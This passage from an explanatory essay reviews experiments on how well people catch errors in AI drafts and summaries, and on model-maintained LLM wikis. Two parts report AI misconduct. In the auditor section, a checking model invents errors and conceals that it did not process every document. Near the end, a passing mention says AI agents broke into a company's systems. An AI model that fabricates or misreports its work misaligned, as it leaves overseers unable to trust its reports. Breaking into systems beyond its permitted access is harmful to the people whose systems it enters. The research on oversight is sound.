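The researchers left measuring doctors' editing time to future work, and inferred their claim about time from how much the drafts differed from real replies. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if doctors edit less than 30% of it, and that editing 75% may take more effort than starting afresh. At least three quarters of the Davis notes with editing data were below that 30% threshold, though he was talking about messages. Training the models on physicians' own writing style reduced the estimated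 editing by 26%.

Zhao and colleagues include one study that did measure time spent on messages. In it, Garcia and colleagues gave 162 clinicians replies drafted by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and found no significant change in how long the clinicians took to answer.

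## Experiments that count how many planted errors reviewers catch

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors a reviewer faced, including those the reviewer missed. Edit rates don't provide that number. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training young doctors to use AI scribes, argues that the published evidence doesn't show whether clinicians catch errors.

One way to get the missing number is to compare every draft with its source after the reviewers have finished. *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students* describes a trial in which researchers compared 117 points in AI-written feedback with the transcripts and found eight misrepresentations and two inventions. Instructors had corrected most of the ten before submitting the feedback, which suggests a catch rate above one half, but ten errors are too few for a reliable figure. At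 that error rate, finding 100 errors would require checking nearly 1,200 points.

Planting errors is quicker because the researchers already know where each error is, and they can show every reviewer the same errors. But planted errors may not resemble the ones a model makes, and people may read differently when they know they are in a study.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested primary care physicians on drafted replies to patients' portal messages. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each went through 18 patient messages with an AI-generated reply to each, and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*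 describes:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each error was missed by 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, so the catch rates for individual errors were between 25% and 35%. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty replies, so c was about one third.

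Only one of the 20 physicians dealt with all four errors, and this may have been luck. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be a 22% chance that at least one would catch all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine) sent each faulty reply unchanged. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, four to eight must have edited each reply but left the error in. Editing a draft therefore does not prove that a physician checked it, which is another reason to distrust edit rates as a measure of review.

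The four errors required different kinds of checking. Physicians could see a typo in the reply itself, but they had to know the current guidance to notice that vaccination advice was out of date. To catch the other two, they had to read the patient's symptoms and think of a diagnosis that the reply left out. *For the record* suggests that omissions are especially hard to identify, yet the catch rates for the four errors were nearly the same. The study was too small to rule out a large difference, because five catches among 20 physicians are consistent with a true catch rate from 9% to 49%.

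The study also had no comparison group that wrote replies without drafts, so it doesn't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. The patients weren't real, either. In practice, a physician may know the child and be more likely to catch the error, or may have many more messages waiting and be more likely to miss it.

The physicians liked the drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use.

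### Wrong advice for physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether physicians who have studied how models fail do better at catching errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

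Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the recommendations unaltered and 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

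| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores ran from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with corrupted advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. That is far better than the one third in Biro's study, but the tasks were different. Qazi's physicians had to produce a diagnosis themselves and could ignore the model. Only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Biro's physicians started with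 a finished reply that they could send unchanged.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. No group worked without a model, so the 14 points measure the difference in performance between wrong advice and right advice, which is probably larger than the difference between wrong advice and none.

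### "Cognitive surrender"

Much larger experiments come from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

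Participants could consult a chatbot built into the questionnaire. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short, confident explanation. In the basic experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

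| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Across all the experiments, people who received a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time, and rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, a catch rate of about one in five.

Shaw and Nave call following the wrong answer cognitive surrender, meaning that people stop reasoning and adopt the machine's judgement as their own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool but continue to think. The 73.2% overstates surrender in this sense because people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have come up with it themselves. It is fairer to compare against the group that had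 no chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people solved 14.3 percentage points fewer of the puzzles than that group did. They consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles, so for every 100 puzzles on which they asked, the wrong advice kept them from solving about 27.

Even so, people with the chatbot did slightly better than people working alone, solving about 51% of the puzzles when its right and wrong answers are averaged together. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65%, and their confidence did not vary significantly with the number of wrong answers they had received.

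Two further experiments tested time pressure and the combination of payment and feedback. In one, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the other, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. In the pooled data, the catch rate was 6.2% under time pressure and 37.1% with payment and feedback. Participants with payment and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in their control group.

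Even people who were paid for accuracy and told their results still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because everyone in the group had both. This matters because an employer can easily pay for accuracy, but can tell reviewers which errors they missed only if somebody else knows where the errors are.

None of the participants was reviewing a document. They had no source to check, but they could verify every answer with a little arithmetic, unlike most statements in a medical note or a wiki.

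### Which explanations have been tested

Researchers often blame fluent wording for missed errors. A model writes a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so the style gives the reader no reason to slow down. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this explanation plausible but says none of the studies it identified tested it directly. Shaw and Nave also mention fluent, confident answers, but their chatbot was always confident, so they had no hesitant answers to compare. A direct test would give reviewers the same errors in hesitant and in polished wording.

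Biro and colleagues thought the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, Medical Economics reports. But they didn't vary the number of faulty drafts, so this remains a guess. The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation, because the Wharton chatbot was wrong about half the time and people still followed it. Vigilance may depend on how often reviewers think the machine is wrong. Without feedback, the Wharton participants had little reason to suspect so many errors, and those who received feedback rejected about twice as many wrong answers.

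The evidence on time pressure is better, because Shaw and Nave assigned the time limit at random. The limit seems to have affected people's ability to correct a wrong answer more than their willingness to reject it. Participants followed wrong answers about as often with the timer (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but those who rejected one rarely found the right answer in time. A hurried reviewer may likewise sense that an entry is wrong but have no time to work out what it should say.

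A draft can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which the reviewer's own judgement doesn't move far enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The experiment doesn't separate anchoring from trust in the product, which would have required some readers to give their own rating before seeing the suggestion.

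The share of wrong outputs that people put right varies a good deal between the three tasks:

| Task | Outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs put right |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 22% | about 33% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 30% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 30% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles, all conditions | about 50% | 19.7% |
| Puzzles, 30-second limit | about 50% | 6.2% |
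| Puzzles, payment and feedback | about 50% | 37.1% |

All of these figures are below one half, although the errors were much more common than they should be in a good knowledge store. The figures come from simulations, and people may behave differently at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in a real clinical trial had adopted a model's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the model's help from those of doctors who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the analysis didn't count errors, and a classifier may miss a doctor who only occasionally accepts a wrong assessment.

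### Remedies

Payment with immediate feedback had the clearest effect, raising the share of wrong answers that people rejected by about 22 points. Reviewers of real notes rarely get such feedback, because nobody knows where the errors are. A team could provide it by planting known errors in the drafts and immediately telling reviewers which ones they missed. The team could also use the planted errors to measure the catch rate continuously. But the effect would probably be smaller, because the Wharton participants received feedback on every answer and a team could plant errors in only a few entries. The team would also have to make sure that no planted error stays in the store.

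Warning people about doubtful output has a smaller measured effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians with AI training. They evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light that averaged the judgements of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or as large as the harm from wrong advice in the 2025 trial.

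The traffic light rated a whole case. Marking doubtful passages within an entry would direct the reviewer more precisely, but the trial doesn't show whether that works better. Either kind of mark could also make reviewers more likely to overlook an error that the models miss. In Skitka's flight simulator, students overlooked events when the automated aid gave no alert, and reviewers may likewise pass over an unmarked sentence or a case with a green light.

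The evidence that putting the source next to the claim helps reviewers is indirect and not very encouraging. Biro's physicians had the patient's message as well as the reply, and most still missed the signs of a blood clot. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even though the correct reading was on the same screen. A link to the exact passage would save reviewers a search, which was the main obstacle for Wikipedia editors with a whole book to get through. It would help less when reviewers can already see the evidence but don't compare it with the draft.

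Reviewers could also give their own answer before they see the draft. None of these experiments tested this, but it would probably help, because someone who has already decided that the ball costs five cents will notice when the chatbot gives ten. Writing a complete answer first would use up the time that the draft was supposed to save, but answering a short question might be enough. For instance, the software could have a physician rate the urgency of a patient's message before showing the drafted reply, which might have exposed two of the four errors in Biro's study.

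Some cheap remedies have already failed, including the instructions, training and "Verify" labels that Skitka tested.

### A second reader

If two reviewers each independently catch a third of the errors, together they will catch about 56%. In practice, reviewers often miss the same errors, because an error that looks plausible to one person tends to look plausible to another. People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. Skitka's pairs missed about as many events as students working alone.

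A language model could serve as the second reader, and several studies have planted errors to see how many a model finds. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) report in *When Auditors Fabricate* that a model found 50% of the errors planted in single documents but only 2.8% of those in large batches. It reported errors that were in none of the documents, such as a "telepathic squirrel", and its output didn't show that it had failed to process everything. The model was best at finding absurd insertions (75%). It found only half of the sentences whose meaning the researchers had reversed, which are closer to the errors that people miss.

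The share of planted errors caught depends heavily on the model and the instructions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models read manuscripts with planted errors. Telling them to verify the content raised the share of errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%, whereas the same instruction did not help Skitka's students. With the ordinary instructions, one model, Pixtral-Large, found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, while the other, Qwen2.5-VL, found almost none of the contradictions between numbers. Neither model is recent, and current ones may do better.

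*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) reversed the usual roles and had a model check a table that people had made from ten publications. The model detected one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random passages, but none of the 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped. It also cited page numbers to support cells that were wrong. A reader may well take a page reference beside a claim as proof that someone has checked it, so a model's references need checking too.

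Parekh and colleagues recommend small batches and an automatic check that every reported error occurs in the text. This check would have removed the false report about the squirrel without any work from the human reviewer, but it can't find errors the model didn't report.

### When people reject correct output

Making reviewers more suspicious doesn't always help, because they can also reject correct statements. In the basic Wharton experiment, people rejected 7.3% of the chatbot's right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a reviewer checking 100 entries, ten of them wrong, would reject about two wrong entries and six or seven right ones. People editing notes probably reject correct statements less often than people solving puzzles. But when most entries are right, review can do more harm than good even if reviewers reject only a small share of the correct ones.

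Payment and feedback also helped here. People who received them followed 92.2% of the right answers, compared with 87.6% in the control group, and rejected more of the wrong ones, so they had not just become more suspicious but had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Physicians sometimes get little benefit from a model that does well alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model may have distrusted its correct answers or failed to ask it the right questions.

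Reviewers can also be wrong when they disagree with a model. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the cases where they disagreed, the model was right. A hospital that counted every human correction as a caught error would therefore overestimate its catch rate and store some new errors.

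## Experiments on people who read the summary and not the source

The physicians and puzzle-solvers in those experiments were completing tasks that researchers scored, while most people who consult a knowledge store just want to know something. Three things about these readers can vary separately: whether they open the source, whether the summary changes what they think or do, and whether they accept its errors. A reader can doubt a summary without opening the source, or still believe a false sentence after opening it.

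### How often people open the source

Google puts an AI Overview, a short model-written summary with links to sources, at the top of many search pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to share it. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these (18%) produced a summary.

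When a search page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits, although 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources.

However, the searches that produced summaries tended to be longer. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced one, compared with 53% of searches with ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who types a full question may need only a one-sentence answer. People might therefore have clicked less on the pages with summaries even without the summaries.

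Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by deciding at random who saw the overviews. In early 2026 they recruited 1,065 American Chrome users, who installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages. The rest got Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out or found a way around it that Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory. In the two main groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure.

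| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search, no overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

An overview reduced clicks by about 38%, or 39.8% in the June 2026 revision that PPC Land describes. Pew's figures imply a similar drop, from 15% of visits to 9%. The last row of the table supports the result, because the two groups behaved almost the same on searches where the extension had nothing to remove. The effect came from overviews at the top of the page, but Google chooses the position, so searches with an overview lower down may differ in other ways too.

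Most of the lost clicks would have been made to find an answer rather than to check one, since someone who opens a page because there is no summary has no summary to verify. Clicks on the links inside the overview are a better sign of checking, and in a later article Agarwal and Sen put these at about 8% of all clicks. If "all clicks" means clicks on pages with an overview, people followed a cited link in about three of every 100 such searches, or nearer ten if it means clicks on every search page. Pew's 1% may be lower partly because Pew counted only the next page a person visited and only the first three links in each summary.

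Even these clicks may not be checks, since a reader may follow a link to learn more. People who clicked through spent about as long on the website whether or not they had seen an overview, so there is no sign that many went there just to look up one sentence.

### One-sided summaries and attitudes

People who read only a summary may still not believe it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,004 American adults after preregistering their hypotheses. Each participant saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

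For 1,608 of the participants, the page also had a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from those results. The researchers had told the model to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms, and they placed the summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The other 396 participants saw no summary. Everyone then rated the issue on six-point scales, said how likely they were to consume the product, and rated their support for a related policy. The table shows how far the average answer moved towards the summary's side, compared with the group without a summary.

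| Points on a six-point scale | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.15 (may be chance) | 0.35 |
| Support for a policy | 0.06 (may be chance) | 0.34 |

Each shift in attitude is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Together, the shifts left people who read about benefits 0.77 points more favourable than people who read about harms, although both groups had the same 12 results in front of them. The differences between the two kinds of summary were not statistically significant, although the table seems to show that warnings are more persuasive than praise.

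A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes further than one in the middle, by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms. Only the difference for harms was clear on its own. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support.

Everything in the summaries was already in the results, and participants spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. But a summary repeated one side's points, and repetition alone may persuade people. No group saw the same paragraph under a human author's name, so the effect of the AI label itself is unknown. In several comparisons, the views of people with more trust in AI shifted further, so trust probably played some part. Summaries of benefits also had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic.

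Real overviews are often less one-sided than these, so the experiment shows the effect a slanted summary can have but doesn't measure the effect of an average one. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because half the participants finished the whole study in under five minutes.

### Bad reviews with good summaries

Computer scientists at the University of California San Diego found a much larger effect when they asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people who had read a model's summary of a customer review said yes 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for people who had read the original review.

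In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explain that they chose cases in which the original review was neutral or negative and the model's summary made it positive. The experiment therefore measures the effect of seriously misleading summaries, not typical ones, on people who can't see the original.

Such summaries were rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports the changes for 1,000 reviews of electronics and four models. With each model, about 4% of the summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The models more often turned a positive review into a neutral one, in 6% to 7% of cases for three of them and 21% for the fourth. If 4% of summaries raise the share of buyers by 31 points and the rest change nothing, the average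 share rises by just over one point, and the summaries that made positive reviews neutral could cancel that increase.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) states that people are "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary. That figure is close to the difference in percentage points between the two purchase rates, 83.7% and 52.3%. The relative increase is 60%. Neither figure applies to AI summaries in general.

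The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported test result implies roughly 690 decisions, about ten per person, and the test wrongly treats each person's answers as independent. But even if each person counted only once, a difference this large between two groups of 35 would be unlikely. A more serious limitation is that no group read a faithful summary. Summaries are shorter and tidier than customers' reviews, and that alone may make a product sound better. The participants also spent no money, and when asked what they would pay, they named prices only 4.5% higher after reading a summary.

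The published paper also reports that models changed a text's overall sentiment in 26.42% of summaries. Some of these apparent changes may be labelling errors. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched the customer's own star rating for 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would appear to change when they hadn't. In the paper's earlier version, three of the four models had measured rates between 14.5% and 16% on product reviews. GPT-4o-mini probably tends to make the same mistake on a review and its summary, so the true rate of false alarms should be lower than 15%.

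Not every change of sentiment is an error, either. In one example, a customer likes a tablet's apps and low weight but is returning it because it has too little storage. GPT-3.5's summary leaves out most of the praise, which changes the label from neutral to negative. A shopper who read only this summary would still learn that the customer is returning the tablet.

### Where the 60% hallucination figure comes from

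News reports often mention a second number from the San Diego paper, a hallucination rate of 60%. Live Science connects it with questions about the products, but UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* shows that the models made these errors in a different test. The researchers gave models short descriptions of political news and asked whether each was true. The news was from after the models' training, and they had no article to consult. Each of the 2,801 items also appeared in a false, negated version.

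The earlier version of the paper gives results for three small models:

| | True news judged true | False news judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 72% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9% | 98% |

The average of the first column is 39.67%, so the models got 60.33% of the true items wrong, which is the published hallucination rate. Much of that rate comes from Phi-3-mini, which answered "false" to nearly everything. A model that wrongly denies an event it has never read about is unreliable, but such denials are weak evidence of how often a model invents things when it summarises a text it has been given. The rate has no bearing on the purchase experiment, because participants there read summaries of reviews that the models had been given.

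### What people learn from a summary

An accurate summary can still leave a reader knowing less than the source would have. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes seven experiments in which Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject through either Google search or ChatGPT, then wrote their advice.

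In the first experiment, the people who used ChatGPT may have received different information from the others. The second experiment therefore limited its 1,979 participants to one query and gave them all the same findings, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews on the topic of a healthier lifestyle. In a fourth, other people rated the advice from the third.

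Melumad and Yun measured depth of learning in several ways:

- how long people spent learning, and how much they felt they had learned
- how much time and thought they put into the advice, and how far they felt it was their own
- how long the advice was, and how much it differed from what other participants wrote
- whether recipients were willing to adopt it

People who had read summaries scored lower on all of these. The difference remained when the summaries included live web links, and in later experiments on topics that mattered personally to the participants. Hedrih gives the direction of the results but no effect sizes, so his account doesn't show how much thinner the advice was.

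Not all of these measures suggest shallow knowledge. Summaries are meant to save time, so spending less time is a loss only if the reader also learns less. Advice may be good even if it resembles everyone else's, since a friend who wants to plant tomatoes doesn't need an original answer. But people's feeling that they had learned less does count against the summaries, because readers who had absorbed the same content faster would have no obvious reason to feel that way. A test of facts some days later would measure knowledge more directly.

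The result suggests that people who know a subject only from a knowledge store's summaries are less likely to notice an unsupported claim in the next entry. People who have worked through the sources can compare the entry with what they learned, and so might notice the problem without looking anything up.

### Errors with the source one click away

To measure whether readers accept a summary's errors, researchers would have to put a false statement in a summary, link it to a source that contradicts it, and record who opens the link and who believes the statement. None of the experiments on summaries described here did all three. Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks but not beliefs, the San Diego participants had no original to open, and the links on Xu's mock pages did not work.

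Xu's experiment still comes close for one kind of error, omission. A summary that mentions only the benefits of raw milk leaves out the harms reported in four of the 12 results. Those results were on the same page, so people could notice the omission without clicking, but the summary still shifted their attitudes. Having the source in view was not enough for them, or for most of Biro's physicians.

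Some of Xu's pages also contained false information, which the researchers corrected afterwards. The model had written the summaries only from the results on the page, so any false statement in a summary probably came from those results. A reader who checked the summary against its source would have found that the two agreed.

To find an error in a summary, a reader has to open the source and then notice the discrepancy, and few readers may do both. Suppose 1,000 people read a summary with an unsupported claim. At Pew's rate, ten click on a cited source. If a third of those notice that the source doesn't contain the claim, as in Biro's study, about three readers find the error. Counting everyone who opened any page from the search results, the number rises to about 30. Readers of a medical record or a company's wiki have more at stake than people googling an everyday question and may check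 more often. But a store that relies on readers to report errors may still need many readers before anyone finds an unsupported claim.

Citations could make this worse if they reassure people who never open them. Pew's figures show that a summary can have several links and still send almost nobody to its sources, but they don't measure whether the links increased trust. An experiment could test this by giving each reader the same summary with no citations, correct citations, or links to unrelated pages. If the unrelated links raised trust as much as the correct ones, readers would be responding to the mere presence of a citation. Such readers would often be wrong, since most of the flagged articles in Wiki Education's audit cited real sources that did not support their claims.

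### When it makes sense not to check

Leaving the source closed is often sensible. Checking takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong. Let L be the loss from acting on an error and k the cost of checking. With the error rate e and the catch rate c as before, checking is worth it if

e × c × L > k

A reader of the overview of The Lark, a restaurant in Santa Barbara, can look up the opening hours on the restaurant's website in 30 seconds, which settles the question (c = 1). A wasted trip takes 40 minutes. If one such statement in ten is wrong, checking saves four minutes on average, so the reader should check. If only one in 100 is wrong, checking saves an average of 24 seconds but takes 30, so the reader may as well go without checking. Hardly any casual reader should search a whole book to check the year in which a lighthouse was automated.

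People can also do better with an imperfect machine than without one, as Skitka's students did with their automated aid. Someone who relied only on summaries they had verified would read about far fewer subjects, and might be wrong about more of them.

The argument assumes that the reader can roughly estimate e. The store's average error rate is a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is wrong, and people new to a subject are the least able to tell which sentences look doubtful. In Xu's experiment, summaries of benefits influenced these people the most. Reading only the summary may also save less effort than it seems to. People whose overviews Agarwal and Sen had removed reported that information was just as easy to find, and they rated the quality of the results no lower.

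The calculation also counts only one reader's loss. If 1,000 people will rely on The Lark's opening hours and one in 100 such statements is wrong, a single half-minute check, correcting any error it finds, saves them an average of 400 minutes in total. Yet each of the 1,000 can reasonably decide not to check. An error can therefore stay in a store for years without any reader having been careless, unless someone has the job of checking for the others.

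## Wikis and working memories that a language model keeps

In an LLM wiki, the language model that writes the pages also does most of the checking. The idea spread quickly after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described his research notes in April 2026. The technology journalist Casey Newton recalls in *An LLM wiki changed how I work* that code, videos and instructions for copying the method seemed to fill the web within hours.

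### Karpathy's design

Karpathy published the method as an "idea file", a short text that users paste into an AI agent, which then helps them set up the wiki. *LLM Wiki (gist)*, a summary of the file, describes three layers:

- The sources are articles, papers and other documents, which the model reads but never changes.
- The wiki consists of pages that the model writes about people, concepts and the sources themselves.
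- A file of rules tells the model how to organise the pages and what to do when a new source arrives.

The model has three operations. To ingest a source, it reads and summarises the document, then updates the affected pages. To answer a query, it searches the pages and cites them, and a useful answer can become a new page. The third operation is lint, named after the programmers' term for checking code automatically. According to *LLM Wiki*, a page of reading notes on the method, the model checks for contradictions, outdated claims, missing links, and pages that no other page links to.

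A single document can change many pages. Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, describe a wiki of this kind that they built at the Chinese company Tencent, and print its page on John V, a sixteenth-century prince of Anhalt-Zerbst. Suppose a model ingests an encyclopedia paragraph about him under Karpathy's design:

1. It writes a summary of the paragraph.
2. It creates a page for John V, with his birth in 1504, his death in 1551 and his family.
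3. It adds him to the pages of his father, his eldest son, his wife, his father-in-law (the Elector of Brandenburg) and his great-grandfather (a king of Bohemia).
4. It updates the pages on Anhalt-Zerbst and on his dynasty, the House of Ascania.
5. It lists the new page in the wiki's index and records the operation in a log.

That makes 11 files from one paragraph, and Karpathy reckons that a model can handle about 15 in one pass. If the model misread the paragraph and gave John V the wrong father, the mistake could end up on three or four pages, which would all agree with each other. A reviewer checking the whole update would have to compare all 11 files with the paragraph.

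Karpathy leaves the human to choose the sources, direct the analysis and ask the questions. The model does everything else, apparently including checking the pages. He argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value, and that a model removes almost all of that burden because it doesn't get bored. But having a model write the pages doesn't make them any easier for a person to check. A hundred sources at 15 files each would mean 1,500 changes to review.

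Turning answers into pages also creates a route for carried-over errors like NELL's, because later answers can cite an earlier wrong one.

Some wikis may have almost no human readers who could notice errors. *LLM Wiki* describes Farzapedia, a wiki about the life of a developer called Farza, who had a model turn 2,500 diary entries, notes and messages into 400 articles. He could check the articles better than anyone else, but he built the wiki for AI agents to consult, not for himself.

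### A journalist's wiki

Newton had Claude build a wiki from everything his newsletter, Platformer, had published since 2020. His fiancé works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Each morning Newton saves a selection of news stories, and a script reads them and identifies where they belong. After just over a month, the wiki had more than 1,440 pages. The page on Meta had over 12,000 words and more than 1,300 links to other pages.

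He calls it the most useful thing he tried all year for his desk work, but says it needs "more or less constant maintenance". Pages grow too long and have to be condensed, and errors in the code stop various processes until he fixes them. He also found Claude's compressed style close to unreadable, so he had another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite much of the system in a style like that of the Associated Press.

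None of this upkeep is fact-checking, and some of it could introduce errors. For example, the model may drop qualifiers when it condenses a 12,000-word page.

Newton checks facts when he needs them. In the summer of 2026, for example, details of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face came out every few days for weeks. Before writing or speaking about the case, he read the wiki's page on it and opened the original sources to make sure nothing he was about to say was invented. The wiki's timelines link to the sources, which makes this easier.

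This review is efficient for what Newton publishes, because he checks only statements that thousands of people are about to read. It does much less for the wiki itself, because the script reads the existing pages every morning to decide where new stories fit, whether or not he has checked them. Newton doesn't mention how many errors he found, so readers can't work out an error rate from his account.

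### Does automating the notes remove the thinking?

*LLM Wiki* summarises an essay on the method by Steven Thompson, who objects that a model can compile notes but can't curate them. He thinks the point of taking notes is to choose what to keep, judge how much an idea matters and connect it to other ideas. A model that takes over this work may produce a tidy collection that could belong to anyone. Thompson says that in his own notes he is building "a record of how my understanding changes".

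Thompson's argument about understanding also matters for review. Melumad and Yun's experiments suggested that people who know a subject only from summaries may be less likely to notice an unsupported claim.

Newton's experience suggests a reply, because his alternative to a model's notes was a neglected set of his own. He used to keep pages on long-running stories by hand, but as they multiplied he updated them less often and became reluctant to start new ones. He still writes a daily journal himself. *LLM Wiki* recommends a similar compromise, in which the model compiles summaries and cross-references while people write the notes that record their own thinking. That would also leave fewer pages that a person has to vouch for.

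### Anthropic's test with 350,000 files

Karpathy reported that with about 100 articles, or 400,000 words, a model could answer questions better from a well-kept wiki than by retrieving passages from the documents. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) describes research that included a much larger test.

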